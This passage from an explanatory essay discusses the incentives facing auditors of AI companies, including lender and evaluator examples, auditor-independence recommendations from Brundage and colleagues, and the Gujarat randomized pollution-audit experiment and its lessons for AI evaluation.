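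### What an auditor gains by being lenient

An auditor can be tempted to misreport in the same way as an auditee. Suppose our lender pays a firm $200,000 a year for its audit and would probably replace a firm that failed it. If a strict report has a 50% chance of costing the firm next year's fee, honesty costs it $100,000 on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm $1 million, leniency costs it $50,000 on average. The firm does better by being lenient as long as the chance of discovery is below 10%.

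METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose. But it relies on AI companies to give it access to models and free use of them for its evaluations and research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked its findings could invite another evaluator next time, so access can create the same dependence as a fee. However, an organisation funded by donations also has a strong reason to protect its reputation for independence.

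Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and withdraws accreditation from bad ones, and they call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the company. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce are among the paper's co-authors, so some of the organisations now evaluating OpenAI helped write the standards they might be judged by.

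### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that such reforms can work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories normally choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

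The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to measure a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes again.
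- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings had been.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed or concealed almost nine in ten violations. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

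Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors. In response, the factories under the new rules cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between factories).

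Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might have achieved much less.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, since an auditor whose client can replace it faces the same temptation in any industry, but the numbers from Gujarat don't. The Gujarat auditors were private firms reporting a single number against a legal limit, and their regulator could punish a factory based on that number. METR and Apollo report on open questions, often with wide uncertainty, and no regulator acts automatically on their answers. The new rules in Gujarat also dealt with dishonest auditors, and would have done much less against a factory that ran its filters only on the day of the visit, which is closer to what Volkswagen did.

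Re-checks would be the hardest part of pollution audits to copy for AI. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later, but a second team at Anthropic would need the same laptops, passes and interviews as the first, and the model might have changed by then. Re-checking a lender's model would be easier, because a second auditor could draw another 400 applicants and run them through a stored copy.

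Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had many firms able to measure smoke, but only a handful of organisations can examine the training of a frontier model, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator could instead start by collecting a fee from every developer and paying the evaluators from a common fund. Developers could still choose their evaluators but could no longer reward a friendly one with a larger fee.
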